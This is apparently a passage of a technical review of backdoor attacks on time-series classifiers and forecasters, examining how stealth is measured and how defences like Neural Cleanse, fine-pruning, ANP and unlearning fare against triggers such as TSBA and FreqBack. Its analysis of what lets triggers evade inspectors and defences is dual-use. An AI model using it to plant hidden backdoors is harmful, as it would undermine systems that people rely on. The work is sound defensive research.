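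They also report the RMS over the top 1% of time steps. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | RMS, all steps (%) | RMS, top 1% of steps (%) | Share of the trigger's energy in the top 1% | RMS, remaining steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 1.4 | 5.6 | 16% | 1.3 |
| ECG5000 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 16% | 1.0 |
| Earthquakes | 0.8 | 6.1 | 58% | 0.5 |
| ElectricDevices | 1.7 | 7.2 | 18% | 1.5 |
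| Haptics | 2.1 | 4.9 | 5% | 2.1 |
| PowerCons | 1.6 | 6.4 | 16% | 1.5 |
| ShapeletSim | 1.2 | 3.9 | 11% | 1.1 |

These seven datasets average 1.4% and all 13 average 2.1%, so the other six must average about 2.9%, twice as much as the seven. Five of those six are multivariate, so TSBA's triggers are probably larger on multivariate data.

An average over channels can also hide a large change in one of them. Jiang and colleagues scale the trigger to each sample and don't mention separate ranges for each channel. Suppose one channel has a range of 10 and another a range of 1. If the trigger is scaled to the larger range in both, a 2% change is 0.2, which is a fifth of the second channel's range.

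Jiang and colleagues take the top-1% figures as a sign that the trigger heavily changes only a small part of each series. The calculated energy shares support this, especially for Earthquakes, where about five of the 512 time steps contain more than half of the trigger's energy. By comparison, a sine wave has only 2% of its energy in its largest 1% of values, and white noise has 8 to 9%. Such concentrated energy is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' description of TSBA's triggers as smooth and persistent across the signal.

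The shares are approximate because the published figures are averages over many series. It is also unclear how Jiang and colleagues chose the top 1%, because they sorted by "absolute signal values", which could mean the trigger's largest values or the underlying signal's peaks. If they meant the signal's peaks, the trigger's own largest values would contain at least as much energy, so the trigger would be at least as concentrated as the shares suggest.

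A concentrated trigger can be smooth or rough. The Earthquakes figures could come from five isolated spikes or from a single smooth bump about 11 steps wide at half its height. Both would have the same RMS, although a viewer might be able to tell them apart.

Jiang and colleagues' average RMS also doesn't reveal the trigger's shape, which determined how much the trigger stood out in the autoregressive example at a similar size. If a series spans about five standard deviations, 2.1% of its range is roughly 0.1 standard deviations, the trigger size in that example.

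The comparison with the powerline hum doesn't separate the effect of the trigger's size from that of its shape either. The hum's RMS is almost five times TSBA's average. A hum with an RMS of 2.1% would look much less suspicious, though it might also work less often. Without a test at equal RMS, we can't tell how much of TSBA's better appearance comes from the shape its generator produces and how much from the smaller change.

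Jiang and colleagues also measured RMS on a different network, a fully convolutional network (FCN), with the attacker controlling training. Their main ASRs are for a TCN, a residual network and an LSTM. If the LSTM is harder to backdoor, the generator might need larger triggers for it. Jiang and colleagues call the universal generator's triggers "equally stealthy" but don't report the RMS of those triggers.

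### Plots and selected examples

Jiang and colleagues plot clean and TSBA-triggered series from ECG5000 and Earthquakes and call the difference imperceptible. These two datasets have the smallest average RMS of the seven in the table. Haptics would have been a harder test, because its average is almost twice that of ECG5000.

Two examples can show that some triggers are hard to see, but not what proportion are. Even if three quarters of TSBA's triggers were visible, two chosen at random would both look clean one time in 16. A researcher would need about 59 random examples, none with a visible trigger, to be reasonably confident that fewer than 5% are visible. Examples chosen for their appearance are weaker evidence than random ones.

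How visible a trigger is also depends on the size of the figure. In a printed panel two centimetres high, 1.1% of the signal's range is about 0.2 millimetres, roughly the thickness of the plotted line. A trigger of that size could be invisible in a journal figure but obvious to a technician who enlarges a quiet stretch of the recording.

Showing the clean signal alongside the triggered one exposes changes that an inspector would otherwise have no reason to suspect. A viewer who sees the two curves overlaid can look for any difference between them, whereas a viewer who sees only the triggered curve has to judge whether it is unusual, which requires knowing how much ordinary signals vary.

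Huang and colleagues plot triggered samples from Eye and conclude that FreqBack changes fewer positions by smaller amounts than the other attacks. They don't give the number of positions or the size of the changes in the main text. FreqBack builds its trigger from waves, and even one wave changes almost every time step. Its penalties on squared values shrink these changes but rarely make them exactly zero. The claim about fewer positions can therefore be true only if Huang and colleagues ignore changes below some threshold, which they would need to report.

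Eye is also an easy dataset to attack, since even PGD almost always succeeds there. On UWave, where PGD does much worse, FreqBack might need larger or more widespread changes to keep its lead. A plot from UWave would show whether it does.

### Two kinds of spectral evidence

Both groups also plot spectra, but for different purposes. Jiang and colleagues compare the Fourier spectrum of a clean series with that of its triggered copy to check whether the trigger visibly alters the signal's mix of frequencies.

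How visible a trigger is in such a plot depends on the vertical axis. When the autoregressive signal is scaled so that its power averages 1 over all frequencies, its power is 39 at the lowest frequency and about 0.026 at the highest. A white-noise trigger with an RMS of 0.1 adds 0.01 at every frequency.

An increase of 0.01 is invisible on a linear axis that reaches 39. On a logarithmic axis, it appears as a 39% rise at the highest frequencies, or about 1.4 dB. Even then, the spectrum of one short series fluctuates by about 100% from one frequency to the next, so a viewer would have to average over many frequencies to see the rise. A trigger can therefore stand out in a suitable statistical comparison even if the spectra with and without it look identical.

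Huang and colleagues instead compare the spectrum of FreqBack's trigger with a heatmap of the model's sensitivity to each frequency. On UWave, the two match for both a bidirectional recurrent network and a convolutional network. This is evidence that the heatmap guided the optimiser as intended, but the heatmap shows which frequencies change the model's output, not which ones occur naturally in the signal. If a network is sensitive to high frequencies and the signal contains almost none, a trigger that matches the heatmap will be easier to see. A useful measure of stealth would compare the trigger's spectrum with the ordinary variation among clean signals.

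### Attention maps

An attention map marks the time steps that influence a classifier's output. Jiang and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which combines the outputs of a convolutional layer:

$$L_t=\max\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,t}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{k,t}}$$

Here A_{k,t} is the output of filter k at position t, T is the number of positions in the layer, and s_c is the score of class c. The weight α_k is large if the class score rises when filter k responds more strongly. L_t is therefore high where the most influential filters respond.

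They drew these maps for the BirdChicken series on which only TSBA's trigger changed the label. The start pattern left the map almost unchanged, while TSBA's trigger altered it more, which is consistent with the attack's success. But if each map explains the predicted class, part of the difference may arise because the maps explain different classes.

A changed attention map doesn't show that a trigger is stealthy, because a person looking at the signal doesn't see the map, and a defender who has the model might find the change suspicious.

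Huang and colleagues compute saliency maps another way, from gradients at scaled-down copies of the input. They conclude that the model responds more strongly to FreqBack's triggers than to those of FGSM and PGD, which helps explain why FreqBack works. But a trigger that strongly affects the model may be obvious or invisible to a person, and the saliency map can't show which.

### The same problem with images and tables

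Image researchers have many more measures of stealth, but these often disagree. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested ten image backdoors on four datasets and three network architectures. They argue that no finite set of tests can measure stealth itself, so they measure "footprints", which are detectable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour.

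Researchers have measured the stealth of image triggers in three spaces. In input space, they measure how much the trigger changes the image. In feature space, they check whether clean and triggered images form separate groups inside the network. In parameter space, they look for a few channels that react unusually strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

To test whether these measures agree, they ranked 76 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate by the size of each footprint. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings, calculated within each dataset. A value of 1 means identical rankings.

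| Spaces compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input and input | 0.69 |
| Feature and feature | 0.61 |
| Parameter and parameter | 0.50 |
| Feature and parameter | 0.42 |
| Input and feature | −0.09 |
| Input and parameter | −0.28 |

Attacks that change the image less tend, if anything, to leave larger footprints in the network's parameters. No attack had the smallest footprint in all three spaces. Even the most balanced one, Grond, was near the 42nd percentile (lower is better) in its worst space. TSBA's RMS and plots cover only input space, so they don't show that its triggered series are hard to distinguish from clean ones inside the network.

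Measures can also disagree about which of two triggers changes an image less. The BadNets attack stamps a small patch on the image, while WaNet slightly warps the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, BadNets has a smaller sum of absolute pixel changes than WaNet (13.2 versus 46.5) but a larger maximum change (0.811 versus 0.173). A spike and a long, shallow drift in a time series would produce the same conflict.

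A small footprint can mean that the backdoor failed. Tajalli and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for BppAttack on the Imagenette dataset from 5% to 0.3%. One of the parameter measures, which tracks how strongly the trigger activates the network's channels, fell from 59.2 to 0.394, but the ASR also fell from 73.6% to 1.0%. An attacker can always make a time-series trigger harder to see by shrinking it, so its size is informative only alongside the matching ASR.

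Their results also show that a trigger's size can differ between training and testing. For the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10, the l₂ norm of the change is 3.43 in the training images and 9.98 at test time. A victim checking the training data and a person monitoring incoming signals could therefore face triggers of very different sizes.

CatBack (Tajalli et al.) reports that tabular data has no accepted measure of imperceptibility, whereas images, text and voice have established ones, including some that model human vision or hearing. It suggests that a good measure for tables should compare each value with its clean counterpart and also check whether relationships between values survive. If a patient's age normally predicts another measurement, a trigger that breaks this link could look odd even if each value is plausible on its own.

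A time series needs the same two checks. RMS measures changes to individual values, while autocorrelation and the correlations between channels measure relationships between values. Because the values have a known order, anyone can compute these correlations without medical or engineering knowledge. But checking a subtler rule, such as the pause that usually follows an early heartbeat, still requires a specialist. The tabular proposal also relies on a comparison with the clean row, which an inspector doesn't have.

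### Tests with people

Jiang and colleagues claim that human inspectors can't detect TSBA's triggers, but they report no test with people. Huang and colleagues rely on plots in the main text of their paper. Wang and colleagues attacked electrocardiogram classifiers but report no test with cardiologists. The visual evidence in all three papers therefore comes from researchers who knew the series contained a trigger.

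A better test would show viewers clean and triggered series one at a time, in random order, and ask them to mark each as altered or unaltered. No viewer should see both versions of the same series, because they might remember the clean one.

The researchers would have to report how often viewers flag each kind of series. Suppose one viewer flags 60% of triggered series and 55% of clean ones, while another flags 20% and 2%. The first viewer catches three times as many triggers but hardly distinguishes them from ordinary signals. A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

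$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

where H is the share of triggered series that the viewer flags, F the share of clean series that the viewer flags, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The first viewer has a d′ of about 0.13 and the second about 1.2. A d′ of zero means that the viewer can't distinguish the two kinds at all.

A small test can easily miss a visible trigger. Suppose viewers make 100 independent judgements, half of them on triggered series, and get exactly 50 right. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 40% to 60%. Viewers who spot one trigger in five and never flag a clean series would be 60% accurate, so this result would barely rule out that level of detection. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take more than 1,000 judgements, and even more if each viewer judges many series, because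 those judgements aren't fully independent.

The results also depend on who the viewers are. A student may miss a change that a cardiologist would find physiologically impossible, while a cardiologist may dismiss a ripple as electrical interference. Viewers should have the tools a real inspector would use, such as zoom and other recordings from the same sensor. Including a few series with an obvious trigger would show whether they are paying attention.

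The test must change when viewers inspect training data, because a wrong label can expose a poisoned series even if nobody notices the trigger. To separate the effects of the label and the trigger, the test should include some series with a wrong label and no trigger. If viewers flag these as often as the poisoned series, the label exposed the attack.

### What a sound test would report

Tests with people are slow, so researchers also need measurements they can apply to every series. Those measurements should cover the same triggers, networks and threat model as the ASR. Attacks are easier to compare if researchers vary the trigger's size and plot each attack's ASR against its RMS. The plot would show whether TSBA still has a higher ASR than the powerline hum when both have an RMS of 2%. Researchers should report the largest change in each channel and the spread over all series alongside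 an average RMS, because one conspicuous trigger in 20 could expose an attack.

Measuring stealth requires roughness and autocorrelation as well as size. Reporting both for the trigger itself is useful, but an inspector can't separate the trigger from the signal, so it is more relevant to compare the triggered series with clean ones. In the autoregressive example, the clean signal has a roughness R₁ of about 0.1, and a white-noise trigger with an RMS of 0.1 raises it by 20%. At 140 time steps, the sampling error in R₁ is about 12%, so a typical triggered series would be rougher than about 95% of clean ones. A trigger of the same size with the signal's own autocorrelation would put the typical series near the 53rd percentile. Calculating these percentiles requires a collection of other clean recordings, but not the clean version of the triggered series.

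Distance to the nearest real signal tests whether the whole series is plausible. The researcher finds the most similar clean series in a separate set and compares that distance with the usual distance between clean series. The set must exclude the original version of the triggered series, because the original would usually be the nearest match and the distance would then only measure the size of the trigger.

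This measure is poor at finding faint additive triggers. Two independent series with unit variance have an average squared distance of 2 per time step, and a trigger with an RMS of 0.1 adds 0.01, an increase of 0.5%. When the steps between neighbouring values are compared instead, the autoregressive signal has an average squared distance of 0.2, and a white-noise trigger with the same RMS adds 0.02, an increase of 10%.

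Comparing whole series is more useful for large changes, such as an inserted heartbeat or a recording rewritten by a diffusion model. Such changes can have a high RMS and still look natural, and a short distance to a real signal would be evidence that they do. But BirdChicken has only 40 series, so even a new real series might have no close match, and a long distance may be due more to the small dataset than to the trigger.

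## Do hard-to-see triggers also escape detectors and defences?

Besides looking at plots, a defender can use software to flag unusual signals, examine a model for signs of a backdoor, or try to remove the backdoor without knowing what its trigger looks like. These are separate tests, because a trigger may blend into the signal and still leave a backdoor that is easy to find in the model, and a defender who finds a backdoor may fail to remove it.

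### Spotting the triggered signal

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data look like and scores how unusual each new time step is. Lin and colleagues tested BackTime, their attack on forecasting models, against two such detectors. GDN predicts each variable from related ones and scores the prediction error, while USAD scores how badly autoencoders reconstruct the data. The researchers trained both on clean data, then used them to search the poisoned training set for altered time steps.

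The main measure of detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen altered time step gets a higher score than an unaltered one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Across five datasets, GDN's AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 and USAD's from 0.50 to 0.54. Lin and colleagues call this close to random guessing. That is fair for most of the results, but GDN's 0.65 on a weather dataset is clearly better than chance.

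GDN also has an F1 score of about 0.50 on the other four datasets, probably because it flagged nearly every step. By default, BackTime makes an injection at 3% of the time stamps, and each injection covers 11 steps, four for the trigger and seven for the target pattern. If the injections don't overlap, the attack alters 33% of all steps. A detector that flagged every step would then have an F1 of 0.496, and GDN's four scores range from 0.497 to 0.501.

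The main results include no conspicuous trigger for comparison, so a low AUC could mean that BackTime's changes are well hidden or that the detectors are poor. The F1 scores also suggest that the detectors searched for whole injections. If so, most of the altered steps belong to the target pattern, which an attack on a classifier doesn't have.

A detector that performs poorly on single time steps can still perform well when its scores are averaged over a whole series. For example, if a trigger covers all 140 steps of a heartbeat and the detector has an AUC of 0.55 per step, averaging gives an AUC of 0.93 for the series, assuming the scores are normally distributed and independent. Neighbouring scores are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a trigger as long as the signal may still be detected even when the results per step are near random.

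*Beyond Immediate Activation*, which presents the forecasting attack TDBA, cites low forecasting error outside the target pattern as evidence of stealth. Like a classifier's clean accuracy, that error measures the backdoored model's behaviour, so it gives little indication of whether a detector would flag the trigger.

None of the papers on TSBA, FreqBack and TrojanTime reports running an anomaly detector on triggered signals. The closest test on a classifier is by Wang and colleagues, who used an autoencoder to screen electrocardiograms. Jiang and colleagues claim that strong defences can't detect TSBA's triggered samples, but all three defences they tested work on the model rather than on individual samples.

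### Three defences that work on the model

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest single change that makes the model assign that class to clean inputs from other classes. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the defender suspects a backdoor and can retrain the model to ignore that change.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor may be using them. The defender then trains the remaining network on clean data to restore its accuracy.

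Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) slightly perturbs neurons' weights and removes the neurons that then cause the most errors on clean inputs. The theory is that perturbing a backdoored network tends to activate the backdoor.

Jiang and colleagues applied all three to their 13 datasets. The table gives the average fall in ASR, in percentage points.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | ANP |
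|---|---|---|---|
| Start pattern | 51.5 | 47.8 | 52.1 |
| Peak pattern | 53.1 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Powerline hum | 33.2 | 65.9 | 71.6 |
| TSBA, attacker trains | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| TSBA, victim retrains | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

TSBA falls by at most 9.1 points on any dataset. Jiang and colleagues conclude that its ASR stays above 80% under every defence. That can't hold when the victim retrains, because the ASR on UWave in that setting is 72.9% before any defence.

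The baseline for these figures is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues say they defended an FCN and measured the falls in ASR from their main results, but those results contain no FCN. The baseline was probably the TCN, because on eight of the 13 datasets the fall under ANP for the start pattern equals the TCN's undefended ASR to the decimal. That would put the defended ASR at exactly 0%. On ElectricDevices, the reported fall is 47.7 points from an ASR of 47.1%, which is impossible because an ASR can't fall below 0%.

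Some of the zeros are also implausible. On KickvsPunch, which has two classes, the TCN with the start pattern would have a clean accuracy of about 51% and an ASR of 0% after ANP. An ASR of 0% means the model never misclassifies a triggered input as the target class, but a model that is right only half the time should still make some of those mistakes after the backdoor is removed. TSBA and the static triggers may really differ, but this table is weak evidence of how much.

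Neural Cleanse has a further problem on small numbers of classes. It usually scores class c by

$$a_c=\frac{|n_c-\tilde n|}{1.4826\,\operatorname{median}_k|n_k-\tilde n|}$$

where n_c is the size of the change that class c needs and ñ is the median size over all classes. A score above 2 on the small side counts as suspicious. With two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so both scores are always 0.67, whatever the attacker has done. Eight of Jiang and colleagues' datasets have two classes. Their defence still removed the static triggers there, so they must have picked the class to retrain in some other way, and those results concern removal rather than detection.

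### The conflict over fine-pruning

Huang and colleagues also pruned 30% of the network and got a very different result for TSBA. The table shows ASR followed by clean accuracy for their single-label attack, both as percentages averaged over five networks.

| Dataset | Before the defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 99.5 / 82.4 | 76.6 / 59.6 | 61.5 / 78.3 |
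| Climate | 100 / 93.5 | 80.0 / 69.5 | 60.0 / 86.2 |
| Stock | 89.6 / 36.8 | 73.5 / 36.8 | 65.2 / 37.2 |
| Epilepsy | 92.9 / 80.4 | 78.6 / 42.2 | 37.6 / 64.7 |
| RacketSports | 95.1 / 78.0 | 78.7 / 51.5 | 54.2 / 60.3 |
| UWave | 99.0 / 73.6 | 58.8 / 29.5 | 55.4 / 55.5 |
| Eye | 90.3 / 89.3 | 65.2 / 68.2 | 36.8 / 82.5 |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls by 24 to 55 points, compared with 2 to 8 points in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. FreqBack's ASR falls by an average of 19 points under the same treatment, ranging from 4 points on Eye to 38 on UWave.

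The poisoning rate is unlikely to explain why Huang and colleagues' backdoors were easier to weaken than Jiang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training data and Jiang and colleagues in about a tenth, and more poisoned examples should normally make a backdoor harder to remove.

Fine-tuning probably matters more. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs on the training set, presumably the clean version. Jiang and colleagues used "default hyperparameters" and don't report the number of epochs or the amount of clean data. On Epilepsy, fine-tuning accounts for 41 of the 55 points, so a defender with less data or time might have achieved far less. A defender who has the whole clean training set could also discard the suspect model and train a new one.

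But fine-tuning doesn't explain the results on UWave, the only dataset in both sets of results. In Huang and colleagues' tests, pruning alone lowered the ASR on UWave by 40 points, and fine-tuning lowered it by only three more. Pruning also cut clean accuracy from 73.6% to 29.5%. Jiang and colleagues report a loss of 3.6 points on UWave for the complete defence, so pruning the same 30% evidently did much less damage to their network. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues removed individual weights instead of neurons from their recurrent and attention networks. Their figures are averages over five networks, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

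The amount of training data also differed. Huang and colleagues trained on 352 UWave series, while Jiang and colleagues trained on about 4,000 if they pooled the standard training and test sets for cross-validation. With more examples, the network may learn a response to the triggers that is more general and harder to disrupt. Jiang and colleagues also refreshed the triggers far more often during training.

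Fine-pruning is a weak defence against TSBA by either result. Jiang and colleagues report that it does almost nothing, while Huang and colleagues report that the pruned Epilepsy model still responds to the trigger more than a third of the time and is 30 points less accurate than a model without a backdoor.

### Finding a backdoor and failing to remove it

Huang and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, using only datasets with at least four classes. They found it hard to reconstruct triggers for time series, so they lowered the threshold for flagging a score as suspicious to 0.8. In a normal distribution, about one value in five is at least that far below the centre, so this threshold risks false alarms. They report no results for clean models, so we can't tell how often false alarms occur.

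Even with this threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged TSBA's target label in only four of 15 cases (five networks on each of three datasets). It flagged a wrong label in one case and no label in the other ten. For FreqBack, it flagged the correct label three times and a wrong one three times.

Identifying the correct target label didn't always help. With the bidirectional recurrent network on Epilepsy, Neural Cleanse identified TSBA's target, but retraining left the ASR at 100%. With the TCN, retraining lowered the ASR from 92.9% to zero but also lowered clean accuracy from 89.1% to 56.4%.

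Huang and colleagues then tested a defender who knew how FreqBack works, changing Neural Cleanse to prefer reconstructed triggers whose spectrum matched the model's frequency heatmap. It now identified the correct label in ten of the 15 cases, including all five on UWave. The chance of getting all five right by guessing among UWave's eight classes is one in 32,768. Removing the backdoor was still difficult, as five of the ten models had an ASR above 90% after retraining.

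A defender who only needs to decide whether to use a model could reject it at this point, but one who has to keep the model is in a harder position. Huang and colleagues tried another repair method, feature shift tuning, which resets the final layer and retrains the whole network on a little clean data. They used 2% of the data, which is about four series for Epilepsy and seven for UWave, too few to cover every UWave class. They report that FreqBack resisted this defence too, but the defence had very little data to work with.

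Some of the optimised triggers might also fool a clean network, but neither study appears to have tested this. Removing the backdoor wouldn't stop such triggers, so an attack could appear to resist every defence because it depended little on the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues instead say TSBA resists defences because its triggers mix deeply with clean signals inside the network.

### Do sample-specific triggers leave a common trace?

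Neural Cleanse searches for one change that works on every input. Jiang and colleagues say TSBA evades it because each input has its own trigger, so there may be no such change. Their results suggest a second reason. The powerline hum is static, but it lost only 33 of its 74 points under Neural Cleanse, while the start pattern lost nearly all of its points. Neural Cleanse is designed to detect backdoors that need an unusually small change, and a trigger that covers the whole series, as the hum does and TSBA's can, may not be small enough.

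In a single-label attack, sample-specific triggers look different but must all lead to the same output, so their effects have to converge somewhere inside the network. A defender could still look for that common effect instead of a common pattern in the signals. TSBA's results with its universal generator make this more plausible, since they suggest that triggers from one generator share some feature.

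The modified Neural Cleanse supports the reply. FreqBack's triggers for one model all follow the same heatmap, and adding that shared feature to the search more than tripled the number of correct detections. TSBA has no heatmap, and Huang and colleagues report results for the modified search only on FreqBack, so we don't know whether a generator's triggers have a shared feature that helps detection as much.

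Sample-specific triggers also had little advantage against fine-pruning in their experiments. With random labels, fine-pruning reduced ASR by an average of 28 points for static noise, 26 for PGD and 24 for FreqBack. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, it reduced ASR by 66 points for the hum and only 3 to 5 for TSBA.

Triggered series can have a common effect on the network without looking suspicious. If the network's internal representation places them in the same region as genuine members of the target class, a defender can't tell the two apart there. In the image study by Tajalli and colleagues, attacks with less visible triggers tended to leave larger traces in the model's parameters, which offers defenders some hope.

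### Unlearning suspicious series

Dong and colleagues looked for such a trace in time-series classifiers by comparing how strongly each channel of an InceptionTime network responded to clean and triggered series from the Coffee dataset. The responses differed clearly when the backdoor worked, especially in the later layers, but hardly differed when it had failed.

Their defence ranks series by the strength of the response in the later layers and treats the top 5% as suspicious. It then trains the model for 20 epochs to minimise

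$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{cl}}),y_{\text{cl}}\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{bd}}),y_{\text{bd}}\big)$$

where "cl" marks the series it considers clean and "bd" the suspicious ones. The minus sign makes the model unlearn the labels of the suspicious series. The weight α falls from 10 to 1 during training.

Dong and colleagues tested the start pattern, the peak pattern and the fastest hum on both InceptionTime and LSTMFCN. The table shows the average of those six results for each dataset, in per cent.

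| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 74.9 | 15.1 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| TwoPatterns | 48.6 | 2.5 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| Coffee | 76.9 | 29.5 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| BirdChicken | 93.3 | 53.3 | 70.8 | 70.0 |

The defence works well on ECG5000 and TwoPatterns, and on TwoPatterns it also restores some of the clean accuracy lost to the attack. Dong and colleagues attribute its failures to small datasets, and 5% of Coffee's 28 training series is only one or two. With LSTMFCN on Coffee, the start and peak patterns both end with an ASR of zero and a clean accuracy of 46.4%, or 13 out of 28. A model that always predicted the non-target class would have the same scores. The second loss may be the cause, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and the model can keep lowering the total loss by giving the suspicious labels less probability.

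The defence needs triggered series to unlearn, and Dong and colleagues assume that 10% of the series carry the trigger. But TrojanTime leaves the victim's training set untouched, and they don't explain where the triggered series would come from. The defence flags only 5% of the series, so at least half of the triggered ones remain among those it treats as clean. If the model has no backdoor, the defence still flags 5% of the series and unlearns their labels, so the defender needs good reason to suspect a backdoor before using it.

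All three triggers in this test are static, and none is designed to be hard to see. The results therefore don't show whether the defence would rank TSBA's or FreqBack's triggered series near the top.

No defence published in 2026 seems to have been tested on backdoored time-series classifiers. TimeGuard covers only forecasting models, including ones attacked with BackTime. Its results don't automatically apply to classifiers, because a forecasting model has no target class for a method like Neural Cleanse to find.
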